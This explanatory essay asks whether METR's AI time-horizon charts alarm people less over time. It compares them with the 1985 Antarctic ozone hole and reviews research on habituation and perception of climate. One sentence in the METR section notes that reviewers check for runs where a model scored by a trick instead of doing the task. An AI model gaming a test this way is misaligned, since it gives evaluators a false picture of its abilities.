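# Habituation, the AI effect and whether AI progress charts lose their power to alarm

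## The claim, and what AI progress charts show

A capability trend chart plots what the best AI systems can do against time. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. The vertical axis shows what METR calls a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The line through the best models has risen steadily since 2019, and many people who follow the field expect it to keep rising.

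One claim about AI progress charts is that they alarm people less as the years pass, even while the abilities plotted on them keep growing. It combines three ideas: that people come to expect a steady rise, that they pay less attention to what they expect than to what surprises them, and that when a machine reaches a milestone, such as beating a chess champion, they decide the achievement counted for less than they had thought.

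One of these statements can be true without the others. People can expect something and still pay attention to it, like a tenant who fully expects to be evicted next month and thinks of little else. Someone may also dismiss AI's results in chess and exams but grow more worried while watching a chart, because a continuous line has no milestone to dismiss. In practice, writers add milestones to the line, at an hour, a working day or a week of human work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) treats the latest point on METR's chart as such a milestone.

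### The basic concepts

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. People who move next to a railway line, for example, stop noticing the trains. AI progress charts are less repetitive, because each new point represents a larger ability than the last, but the line rises by about the same amount each time.

A shifting baseline is a standard of what is normal that moves towards recent experience. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, the obvious comparison was with the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had reached about half that (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Anyone whose baseline keeps moving up to the last model sees only another doubling, although 12 hours is also nearly two hundred times the four minutes or so that GPT-4 reached three years earlier.

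The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. Unlike habituation, it changes people's judgment, and they can give reasons for the new judgment. For example, they may say that chess turned out to need search and not thought.

Salience is how readily something draws and holds attention, and surprise is the gap between what people expected and what they observed. The two often go together, as they did when scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, which almost nobody had predicted. But an event can be salient without being surprising, such as an election held on a date everyone knows in advance.

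On a doubling trend, a very large change can come as no surprise. Suppose the time horizon has gone from one hour to two to four, and everyone expects the next model to reach eight. If it does, nobody learns anything about the trend, but the horizon has still grown by four hours, as much as the previous model's entire horizon.

### Level of concern and alarm value

People's level of concern is how worried they are at a given time. The alarm value of a new reading is how much it adds to their concern or their demand for action. Arguments about habituation go wrong when they treat the two as one quantity.

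A reader might rate her worry about AI at 2 out of 10 before seeing four yearly readings of a chart, then at 5, 7, 8 and 8 after each one. The alarm values are the increases in her rating, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the fourth year the chart no longer raises her worry, even though her worry is at its highest. A pollster who asked only how worried she is might conclude that the claim is false, but the claim is about how much each reading adds to her worry.

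Her neighbour stays at 2 throughout. The fourth reading also has an alarm value of zero for him, but that is because he never found the chart alarming, not because he got used to it. To tell these two people apart, a researcher needs to measure the same people repeatedly, before and after new readings, which a single poll cannot do.

Zero is also not necessarily a mistake. If the first reader understood in year one that the trend would probably continue, some of her later concern was already warranted then, and by the time she reaches 8 she may have accounted for the next several points. In that case, only a point off the trend line should change her level of concern.

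### How METR builds its chart

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI performance in time, a unit people already understand. METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. According to Lee, the hardest take about 30 hours, and one in between, rewriting a trading program to run on graphics chips, took human programmers about eight.

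METR then hires skilled professionals and times them on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR gives them generally the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work as fast as they can. It assigns each task the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. When METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate, mostly for long tasks. In January 2026, it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

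Next, each model attempts every task several times, six in METR's current procedure and about eight in the version that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Reviewers look for runs in which the model scored by a trick instead of doing the work. METR can summarize a model's results in a single number because the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether the model will succeed at it, as METR reported when it announced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

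METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each model's results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the model's predicted chance of success, and k the steepness of the fall. H is the 50% time horizon, because at t = H the formula gives exactly one half. With invented values of H = 2 hours and k = 1, the model has an 80% chance at a half-hour task, 50% at two hours and 20% at eight hours. Its 80% time horizon is then half an hour, a quarter of the 50% figure. Real gaps can be about this wide. On the 80% version of the chart, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose 50% horizon METR puts at 16 hours or more.

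Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

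METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, using a logarithmic vertical axis. Every doubling takes up the same height on this axis, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the New York Times that METR had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line" (the article ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*).

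Equal steps on the chart are not necessarily equally hard for a machine, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. Tasks got barely any harder for the models as the time humans needed rose from about 2 to 30 minutes, so the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

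### The readings so far

The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The ranges are METR's confidence intervals. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

The most recent reading is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. This update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued, though models did less well at work that calls for judgment. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6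 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | METR |
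| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5–66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on the new tasks | Faisal |

The rows are not strictly comparable. On 3 March 2026, according to its update log, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting in the curve fitting, that had affected its measurements. The January figures are from before the fix, and Lee's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from after it. That probably explains why Joel Becker, a METR researcher Lee also quotes, remembered a different figure for the same model, about 14 and a half hours. The November reading also used a different set of tasks.

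The ranges are also a reason for caution. In a note published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors said of an earlier estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The same author considers the slope of the long-run trend far more important than any single point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this view. It allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

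That slope depends on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 release, METR got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. Both Faisal and Newsroom America wrongly give the original chart's doubling time as four months; it was seven. Over a year, the horizon grows less than fourfold if it doubles every 196 days and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

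Whether a reading counts as a surprise therefore depends on which trend a person expected. In April 2026 Lee estimated that, at a doubling every six or seven months, models would manage week-long tasks some time in 2027. A 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings above the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. At seven months per doubling, models would reach 40 hours about a year after that release; at 3.6 months, they would reach it in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Allowing for the change of tasks, its reading was several months early for anyone who had learned the 2025 trend and roughly on time for anyone who had updated to the faster one.

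### Three positions

People can accept all of these numbers and still disagree about how the charts affect those who see them. One view is that habituation and the AI effect make each new reading less alarming even though the danger, if there is one, has not shrunk, so the public and governments respond less than they should.

Others hold that the discounting is mostly correct. A milestone often turns out to require less than people supposed, and a benchmark score may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Naam argues that horizons on tasks inside AI companies are far shorter than the charts imply. Someone who takes this position can agree that alarm value is falling, but disagrees with the first view about whether anybody is making an error.

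The remaining position is that the charts keep their power to alarm. METR's graph has reached investors and company executives as well as researchers, and a line that bends upwards can surprise even people who expected it to rise. If this is right, people should stay about as alarmed with each new data point, or become alarmed again when one lands well above the trend.

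## Why the 1985 ozone hole finding came as a surprise, and what it changed

If surprise is what alarms people, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole should be a good example. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. Whether the surprise led to the treaty needs checking, as does the inference that a change everyone expects, like the rise of AI capabilities, will never get such a response.

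### What scientists expected before 1985

A thin layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, sits high in the atmosphere and absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) date from the 1930s. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are not flammable, corrosive or toxic. In 1973 researchers suggested that chlorine would destroy ozone in a long chain reaction. A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs are stable enough to reach the ozone layer intact, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Richard Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator on ozone, told this history to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*.

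Americans reacted to the theory before anyone had measured any ozone loss. Benedick said in a 2001 address that press coverage between 1976 and 1978 led millions of people to stop buying CFC sprays, and that the market collapsed before the government regulated it. A federal ban on CFCs in aerosols followed in October 1978, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. The ban removed the most familiar CFC product from American shops, and public interest probably fell afterwards, although people in Britain still worried about spray cans and Concorde's exhaust in the early 1980s.

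The forecasts also became less worrying. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. By 1982 its estimate had fallen to 5 to 9%, according to NJIT. Scientists expected the damage to appear first about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone to lose, so the total amount overhead would hardly change. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, put the expected global loss at about 1% per decade. Ozone varies naturally by much more than that, and instruments drift, so researchers did not expect to detect the loss for at least a decade.

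### The Halley Bay record

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which uses the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground to determine how much ozone is overhead. The result is in Dobson units. One unit is the amount of ozone that would form a pure layer 0.01 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure and 0°C, so 300 units would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.

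Jonathan Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977 and inherited a backlog of readings on handwritten sheets. For an open day, he decided to compare that year's ozone with older values. He recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he expected the values to match, which would reassure the public that they could keep using spray cans. They did not match, so he worked through the rest of the backlog to see whether he had picked an unusual year, and found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s.

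Before the decline, spring ozone at Halley was about 300 Dobson units. By 1983 the monthly mean was below 200, according to the University of Reading. Published figures for the loss range from about 30% to about 40%, depending on the years compared. At the forecast rate of 1% per decade, losing a third would take more than three centuries. The comparison is a little unfair because the modellers were forecasting a global average, not ozone at one station in October. But in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin objected to treating models of the atmosphere at 30 degrees north as a guide to the whole planet.

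An instrument fault was the obvious alternative explanation. The Survey had replaced the Halley spectrophotometer around the start of 1982, in the middle of the decline, but had calibrated the new one against the UK Meteorological Office's standard before sending it south. Both instruments gave October values far below the March values, a pattern absent from the records of 1957 to 1973. A fault that appeared only in October would have been strange, since the instruments were at practically the same temperature in both months. The scientists set very generous limits of 30 Dobson units either way on any correction, and ozone had fallen by about 100.

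They also checked whether winds could have carried the ozone away without destroying it, but the circulation of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged, which left chemistry as the likely explanation. In a 1999 interview with Steve Norton, *Interview of Joseph Farman*, Farman said he had dismissed slight downward trends in his own earlier data as noise because they differed between two Antarctic stations, and that the team took some time to decide that this decline was real.

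The missing chemistry depends on cold. In the Antarctic winter the ozone layer cools below −78°C and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud surfaces turn chlorine into an active form, which destroys ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Farman and his co-authors proposed that extreme cold made Antarctica unusually sensitive to chlorine, but researchers worked out the role of the clouds only later.

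### What NASA did with its satellite data

The popular story that a NASA satellite detected the hole first and that its software discarded the data is partly wrong. Benedick repeated it to the Senate, and the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt repeated it for years. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Schmidt explains that he looked for a reference for the story and found that it was partly wrong.

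The satellite, Nimbus-7, had been in orbit since 1978. NASA's software converted its measurements into ozone totals by comparing them with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software could not reliably interpret readings far below that range, so it flagged them. The flagged readings stayed in the record, and the data managers could see how many there were.

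Satellite data were processed about nine months late, so the readings for October 1983 had to wait until mid-1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, staff then noticed the surge of flagged readings within hours. They suspected the satellite's instrument, which was several years past its design life, but soon ruled that out. They then looked for ground measurements and found that the South Pole station had reported about 300 Dobson units for the same month, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The station's figure was wrong because somebody there had been reading the wrong channels on the ground instrument, but nobody announced that until 1986. Halley's readings could have settled the question, but the British had not sent them to the international archive.

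Good South Pole readings arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite data. In December the NASA team submitted an abstract for a conference to be held in Prague in August 1985. The British paper came out in May 1985, before the conference.

There were other near misses. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites confirmed values of around 200 at Halley. The centre forwarded his letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team in Maryland, which in any case had not yet processed the data. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but few people paid attention.

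Bhartia and McPeters worked on the satellite data, so they have an interest in this version. Farman, by contrast, thought that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged readings. But the abstract, which Schmidt has posted, predates the British paper. Schmidt attributes the delay more to poor communication between groups than to blind faith in an algorithm.

Scientists' expectations were still partly to blame. The software's range reflected the ozone levels they thought possible, and when the satellite and South Pole readings disagreed, the "normal" figure was the wrong one. Bhartia and McPeters write that Shanklin's low readings were not surprising in themselves, because values of about 200 Dobson units had appeared in satellite data over Antarctica since 1970. They were surprised by the decline over the years, which is the kind of change a chart shows. Schmidt disagrees about the earlier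 values and says there were none below 200 before 1983.

### A slow decline that became sudden news

The ozone hole had been developing for about a decade by 1985. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, described a smooth decrease that had begun in about 1975 and occurred only in spring. According to the University at Albany's *Measured Ozone Depletion*, the first signs are visible with hindsight in the data for about 1976, and the loss sped up in the 1980s. The public learned about this decade of loss within a few months. The British graph appeared in May 1985, and the New York Times printed a NASA satellite map of the hole on 7 November.

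If the Survey had instead published each October's figure as soon as it came in, readers would probably have taken the first few for noise, as Farman had done with his earlier trends. A fall of 100 Dobson units over eight years averages only about 12 a year. By about 1980 the decline would have been hard to deny, and by 1983 anyone following the figures would have had several years to get used to it. The experiments on gradual change bear on whether that would have made them less alarmed.

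Publishing the measurements every year would have spread the surprise over several years, but only better models could have removed it. The models predicted a loss of 1% per decade, or about 3 Dobson units, while ozone over Halley was falling by four times that amount in an average year. The pace of the decline mattered too, since a much slower loss would have stayed hidden in the natural variation. But the decline was shocking mainly because the forecasts were so wrong and nobody had been looking at spring.

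AI charts differ on both counts. METR's first time-horizon chart, in 2025, did have something in common with the Halley graph, because it showed six years of growth at once to people who had never seen it measured. Since then, new readings have landed fairly close to a trend the audience already knows. They have usually followed within months of a model's release, so a large surprise has little time to build up.

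Benedick draws a different lesson from the same data, noting that chlorine over Antarctica rose for decades from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, which began to collapse only when chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. Someone watching a chart of chlorine would have seen a dull, steady rise and no sign of the coming collapse. A chart of AI capabilities could mislead people in the same way, because it shows what models can do but not what happens as a result, so people who are used to the trend may not be prepared for its consequences.

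### How much the hole mattered for the Montreal Protocol

The Protocol originally required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, according to the White House. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. UKRI, the British government's research funder, says the ozone research led directly to this agreement. It cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later if the three scientists had not found the hole when they did.

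NERC (2023), the research council that commissioned the estimate, has an interest in it because it counts the discoverers among its own scientists. The NASA abstract is a bigger problem for the estimate, because it means the satellite team would have presented the hole in Prague in August 1985 even if Farman's team had not published three months earlier. Schmidt thinks that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have reported it soon enough, with similar effects on the negotiations. A delay of five to ten years makes sense only if the hole had stayed unknown for most of that time, which is unlikely because so many people were measuring ozone by 1985.

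Benedick says the hole had little or no influence on the Protocol. He told the Senate that, during the talks, most scientists considered it an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Researchers were still debating whether chlorine, unusual air movements or the solar cycle was responsible. Measurements elsewhere did not help the case for controls either, because thirty years of records showed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Benedick describes the Protocol as a preventive measure based on theory, not a response to harmful events.

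Other evidence supports his account of the science that the delegates used. Signs of global depletion began to emerge during the talks, but Hoffman and Wells, in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, report that neither the negotiators nor the American officials who wrote the domestic rules took these preliminary findings into account. The effort to control CFCs also began before the hole was discovered. In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it intended to freeze production.

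But even if negotiators left the hole out of the scientific case, the ministers who had to approve the treaty could still have seen the satellite map in a newspaper. Bhartia and McPeters take roughly this position. They write that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, but greatly helped the public and policymakers accept the treaty's demands on a very large industry. Shanklin also credits the picture, which politicians could grasp at once, along with the link to cancer and the availability of substitutes.

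The timing is consistent with the finding having some influence on policy, but does not prove it. In September 1986, sixteen months after the British paper, DuPont and a major industry lobby supported limits on CFCs. In December the United States proposed to cut them by 95%, before reducing the proposed cut to 50% the following April. Yet manufacturers had already said in June 1986 that substitutes were possible at a high enough price, and a company that expects to sell the substitutes has its own reasons to accept limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that firms such as DuPont and its British rival ICI played an important part in shaping their governments' positions. The hole probably made ratification easier and agreement quicker, though nobody has good grounds for estimating how many years it saved.

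### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

The events of March 1988 fit the surprise theory less neatly. In June 1987 a NASA scientist, Donald Heath, had reported that satellites showed a 4% loss of ozone over seven years. NASA sponsored an international group, the Ozone Trends Panel, to check this. The panel corrected the existing ground and satellite records and looked for a long-term trend in them; it did not discover a new hole. According to NJIT, it concluded that the Northern Hemisphere had lost 1.7 to 3% of its ozone between 1969 and 1986.

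That is less than a tenth of the loss at Halley, over a longer period. It was found through a statistical reanalysis, and nobody could photograph it. Yet within days DuPont, which had invented CFCs and made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced it would phase them out completely.

On 22 February three US senators challenged DuPont to honour its mid-1970s promise to stop making CFCs if anyone showed them to be a threat to health. On 4 March the chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise but declined to stop production. About three weeks later the company said it would stop, and Heckert described the panel's report as "important new information". The Los Angeles Times covered the decision in two articles, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* and *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

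Heckert's explanation suits DuPont, but there are others. The company led the search for substitutes in a CFC market worth $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont's share of that was only about $600 million. A worldwide phase-out would push every customer towards new chemicals that DuPont hoped to be first to sell. By August it was trying to open a plant to make them, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported. The Protocol was already set to eliminate half the CFC market. DuPont also gave no timetable, and promised to stop making CFCs only as substitutes became available, which for the main uses was at least five years away.

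These interests explain why DuPont could agree, but it had the same interests on 4 March, when it refused. The most obvious change in between was the panel's report. The Senate also voted unanimously for the Protocol that month, and a company might well read such a vote as a sign of stricter rules to come. Still, the report very likely determined the timing, even if commercial calculation made the decision possible.

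Besides studying ozone trends, the panel examined the Antarctic losses, using results from a 1987 expedition. Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs in those losses beyond dispute. DuPont therefore learned from the same report that its product was behind the hole and that ozone was thinning over the places where its customers lived.

The trend was also unexpected. The models had predicted no global depletion for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels, so a loss of 2 or 3% contradicted the forecast, as the hole had. For Benedick, that failure was the most alarming part of the report. If the models behind the Protocol had missed both losses, they were probably underestimating future ones as well. A measurement that matches the forecast, however high, doesn't give people this reason to worry.

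The episode does count against the stricter claim that only a focusing event can move people to act. A focusing event is sudden and visible, like the satellite map of the hole or perhaps the AI security incidents of 2026. But the panel's main finding was a small number in a long report, and both officials and DuPont acted on it. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the head of the EPA cited the panel in September 1988 when he said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Protocol's cuts. Governments later extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

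## The case that people get used to a steady trend

People who follow AI charts see a new point every few months, whereas the public had no time to get used to the ozone hole. The argument that each new point therefore alarms them less is based on laboratory research on habituation and on research into how people perceive a slowly changing climate. None of this research was about AI, so the argument depends heavily on whether the findings apply to AI charts.

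### Habituation in the laboratory

Habituation is one of the simplest kinds of learning and does not require a brain. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched. If the touching continues, the leaflets reopen and stop folding. Folding interrupts photosynthesis, so a *Mimosa* that stayed folded through every rain shower would lose a lot of daylight without any benefit.

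Psychologists identify habituation by a list of characteristics that goes back to two papers from 1966 and 1970. In August 2007, researchers who study habituation in many different species met to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) presents the revised version, which leaves most of the nine older characteristics largely unchanged and adds a tenth.

As a stimulus repeats, the response to it shrinks, often exponentially, until it levels off at or above zero. If the stimulus then stops for a while, the response recovers at least in part. A different stimulus can also restore the response without a break, which psychologists call dishabituation. For example, a rat that has stopped jumping at a tone may jump at it again after a sudden flash of light.

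Habituation is also specific to the stimulus, unlike tiredness. Tired muscles would weaken an animal's response to everything, but a habituated animal still responds to a stimulus that is different enough. If a sleeping cat's brain has stopped reacting to a 500-hertz tone, it won't react to a 600-hertz tone either, but it will react strongly to one at 1,000 hertz.

*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the revised list of habituation's characteristics. Responses decline faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and a very intense stimulus may produce no measurable decline. The characteristic added in 2009 is that some effects of repetition last for hours, days or weeks.

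### Which characteristics a chart could meet

Readers of a chart that METR updates every few months could easily rate their alarm lower after each update until the ratings levelled off. Falling ratings alone would be weak evidence of habituation, because the readers might be tired of AI news in general, or might have drawn the right conclusion from the first few points and have nothing left to learn. To rule out general tiredness, a researcher would have to show that the same people still react to other kinds of AI news.

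Recovery after a break is harder to test. In many experiments the response comes back within minutes or hours, so this kind of habituation would have worn off long before METR published its next point. A decline that lasts from one update to the next needs a different mechanism. In the model of Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, recent exposure weakens the response only briefly, but an animal also learns to associate the stimulus with the place where it occurs. Being in that place then leads the animal to expect the stimulus, which weakens the response even after a long gap. The familiar graph could work like the place for someone who follows AI, since opening it already brings to mind another point on the line.

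A long pause in the updates also would not show whether readers had habituated. In the laboratory, the tone is the same before and after the break, but AI would keep improving during the pause. If METR published nothing for a year and its next update alarmed readers, they might have recovered from habituation, or they might be reacting to a time horizon several times longer.

Dishabituation is easier to look for. A researcher could show people the same chart before and after a serious security incident involving AI agents and see whether those who had been unmoved by it now found it alarming. If they had habituated, their alarm should return, but less strongly after each further incident, because dishabituation weakens with repetition. However, people may learn something from a security incident about what the abilities on the chart can do, whereas a rat learns nothing about a tone from a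 flash of light. Renewed alarm could therefore be a sensible change of mind.

Other items on the list make a chart seem like a poor candidate for habituation. It is updated only a few times a year, and such infrequent repetition should slow any decline in response. The stimulus also changes each time, and it is unclear whether a doubled time horizon is more like the 600-hertz tone or the 1,000-hertz one. But a dot on a graph is a weak stimulus for most people, and responses to weak stimuli decline fastest.

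### When repetition raises alarm

Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitization. Gershman explains both effects with one model. An organism estimates how strong some condition in its surroundings is, and responds according to the probability that the condition exceeds a danger threshold:

response = Φ((m − T) / s)

Here m is the organism's best estimate, s is its uncertainty, T is the threshold, and Φ is the function that turns a distance from the threshold into a probability under a bell curve. Each repetition reduces the uncertainty. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2, reducing the uncertainty from 1 to 0.3 lowers the probability of danger from 38% to 16%, and the organism calms down. If the estimate is 0.8, the same reduction raises the probability from 62% to 84%.

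How people react to METR's chart could depend on how capable they think AI must be to be dangerous. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it can do a year's work unaided may feel safer with each uneventful reading far below that level. Someone who thinks a week's work is enough may find his fear confirmed by each new reading after GPT-6 Astra, even if he predicted it exactly. In Gershman's account, habituation is a good inference about which signals an organism can safely ignore, but it goes wrong if the threshold is in the wrong place. The case for worrying about habituation to AI charts therefore also has to assume that people have set the threshold too high, and research on habituation can't show whether they have.

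### Comment on unusual weather

The best evidence that whole populations get used to a slow change comes from Twitter. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues collected 2.18 billion tweets posted by 12.8 million users from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to count weather tweets in each county and week, and compared the counts with local temperatures. Their fixed reference was the average temperature for the same county and week of the year in 1981–1990.

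Since the 1980s, temperatures have changed by different amounts in different places and seasons. The researchers used this variation to test whether people comment less on the same departure from the old average where it has become common. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and permanent differences between counties.

People comment less on unusual temperatures that recur. In the coldest quarter of the data, people tweeted more about the weather when it was colder than the reference, but the increase was smaller if their county had seen similar cold between two and eight years earlier. After more than five such years in a row, the cold was no longer remarkable. Comment on unusual heat in hot, humid weather faded even faster, although this estimate is less precise, and the effect of heat shrinks when the sample includes dry places. The researchers concluded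 from the cold-weather results that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to what they experienced two to four years ago.

The decline in comments about the weather would be good news if it meant people had adapted, for instance by insulating their houses. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention weather, using two methods that score positive and negative words. Harsh temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of repeated exposure, even though people were commenting on the weather less.

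Attention faded while the harm did not, which is the pattern that worries people about AI charts. However, the failure to find adaptation in mood does not show that none took place. Tweets about the weather also measure salience more than alarm, since someone who mentions the cold is not necessarily worried about it. And because the researchers compared counties, they could not observe individuals getting used to the weather.

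News coverage may have contributed. Media organisations wrote less than 5% of the tweets, but editors who lose interest in unusual weather could lead their readers to lose interest too. Similarly, an editor who has run five stories about METR's line may turn down a sixth, and readers would then hear less about AI progress without having got used to it.

Moore and colleagues also applied their moving baseline to 40 high-emissions simulations of the American climate up to 2100. The country becomes far hotter than its 1981–2010 average, but under the moving baseline a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and about a quarter of years are cooler than expected. If the baseline works this way, Americans could live through a century of severe warming and seldom find a year's average temperature surprising.

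The projection covers only average temperatures. The researchers think storms, fires and floods may be harder to get used to, which fits the idea that focusing events still affect people who have become used to a trend. They are also cautious about drawing political conclusions from people's comments. In a preliminary comparison of counties, belief in climate change was related to temperatures measured against the moving baseline, but they say the link needs more study.

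### Why gradual change looks like noise

The Twitter users lived through the changes in their weather. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, reports experiments closer to the case of AI, in which people saw graphs. The researchers told 799 people in the United States about Townsville, an invented town where residents skate on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both, with correlations from 0.1, which is barely visible, to 0.7.

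Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. Among the 766 people left after exclusions, the average rating was 6.6 for the temperature graphs and 7.5 for the lake records. This is a modest effect. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports the difference as 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40), with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. Strangely, the people who saw the lake records also perceived a larger change in temperature than the people who saw the temperature graphs.

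The result held for real places. Liu and colleagues took the five lakes with the strongest freezing trends from an international database and showed 247 new participants either the lake's freezing record or the local winter temperatures. The average rating was 7.76 for the freezing record and 6.71 for the temperatures. Because the researchers chose the clearest cases, the experiment provides little evidence about lakes with weaker trends.

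They suspected that the yes-or-no records made the change look sudden. In another experiment, with 398 recruits, 73% of those who saw a lake record reported a point where the pattern shifted, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither kind of graph contained such a point, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. People who reported a sudden shift also gave higher ratings for the impact of climate change, whichever graph they saw. The apparent shift may have alarmed them, or people who already thought the impact was large may have been more likely to see one.

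To explain the illusion, the researchers wrote a program that searches for a sudden shift. For each year, it calculates how well the data fit one average up to that year and another afterwards. Winter temperatures vary a good deal from year to year, so the program has to allow for scatter. A slow rise fits inside that scatter, and no single year stands out as the moment of change. The freezing record is only a yes or no for each year, so the program makes no such allowance, and a run of ice-free winters counts as evidence that the odds of freezing changed at a particular date.

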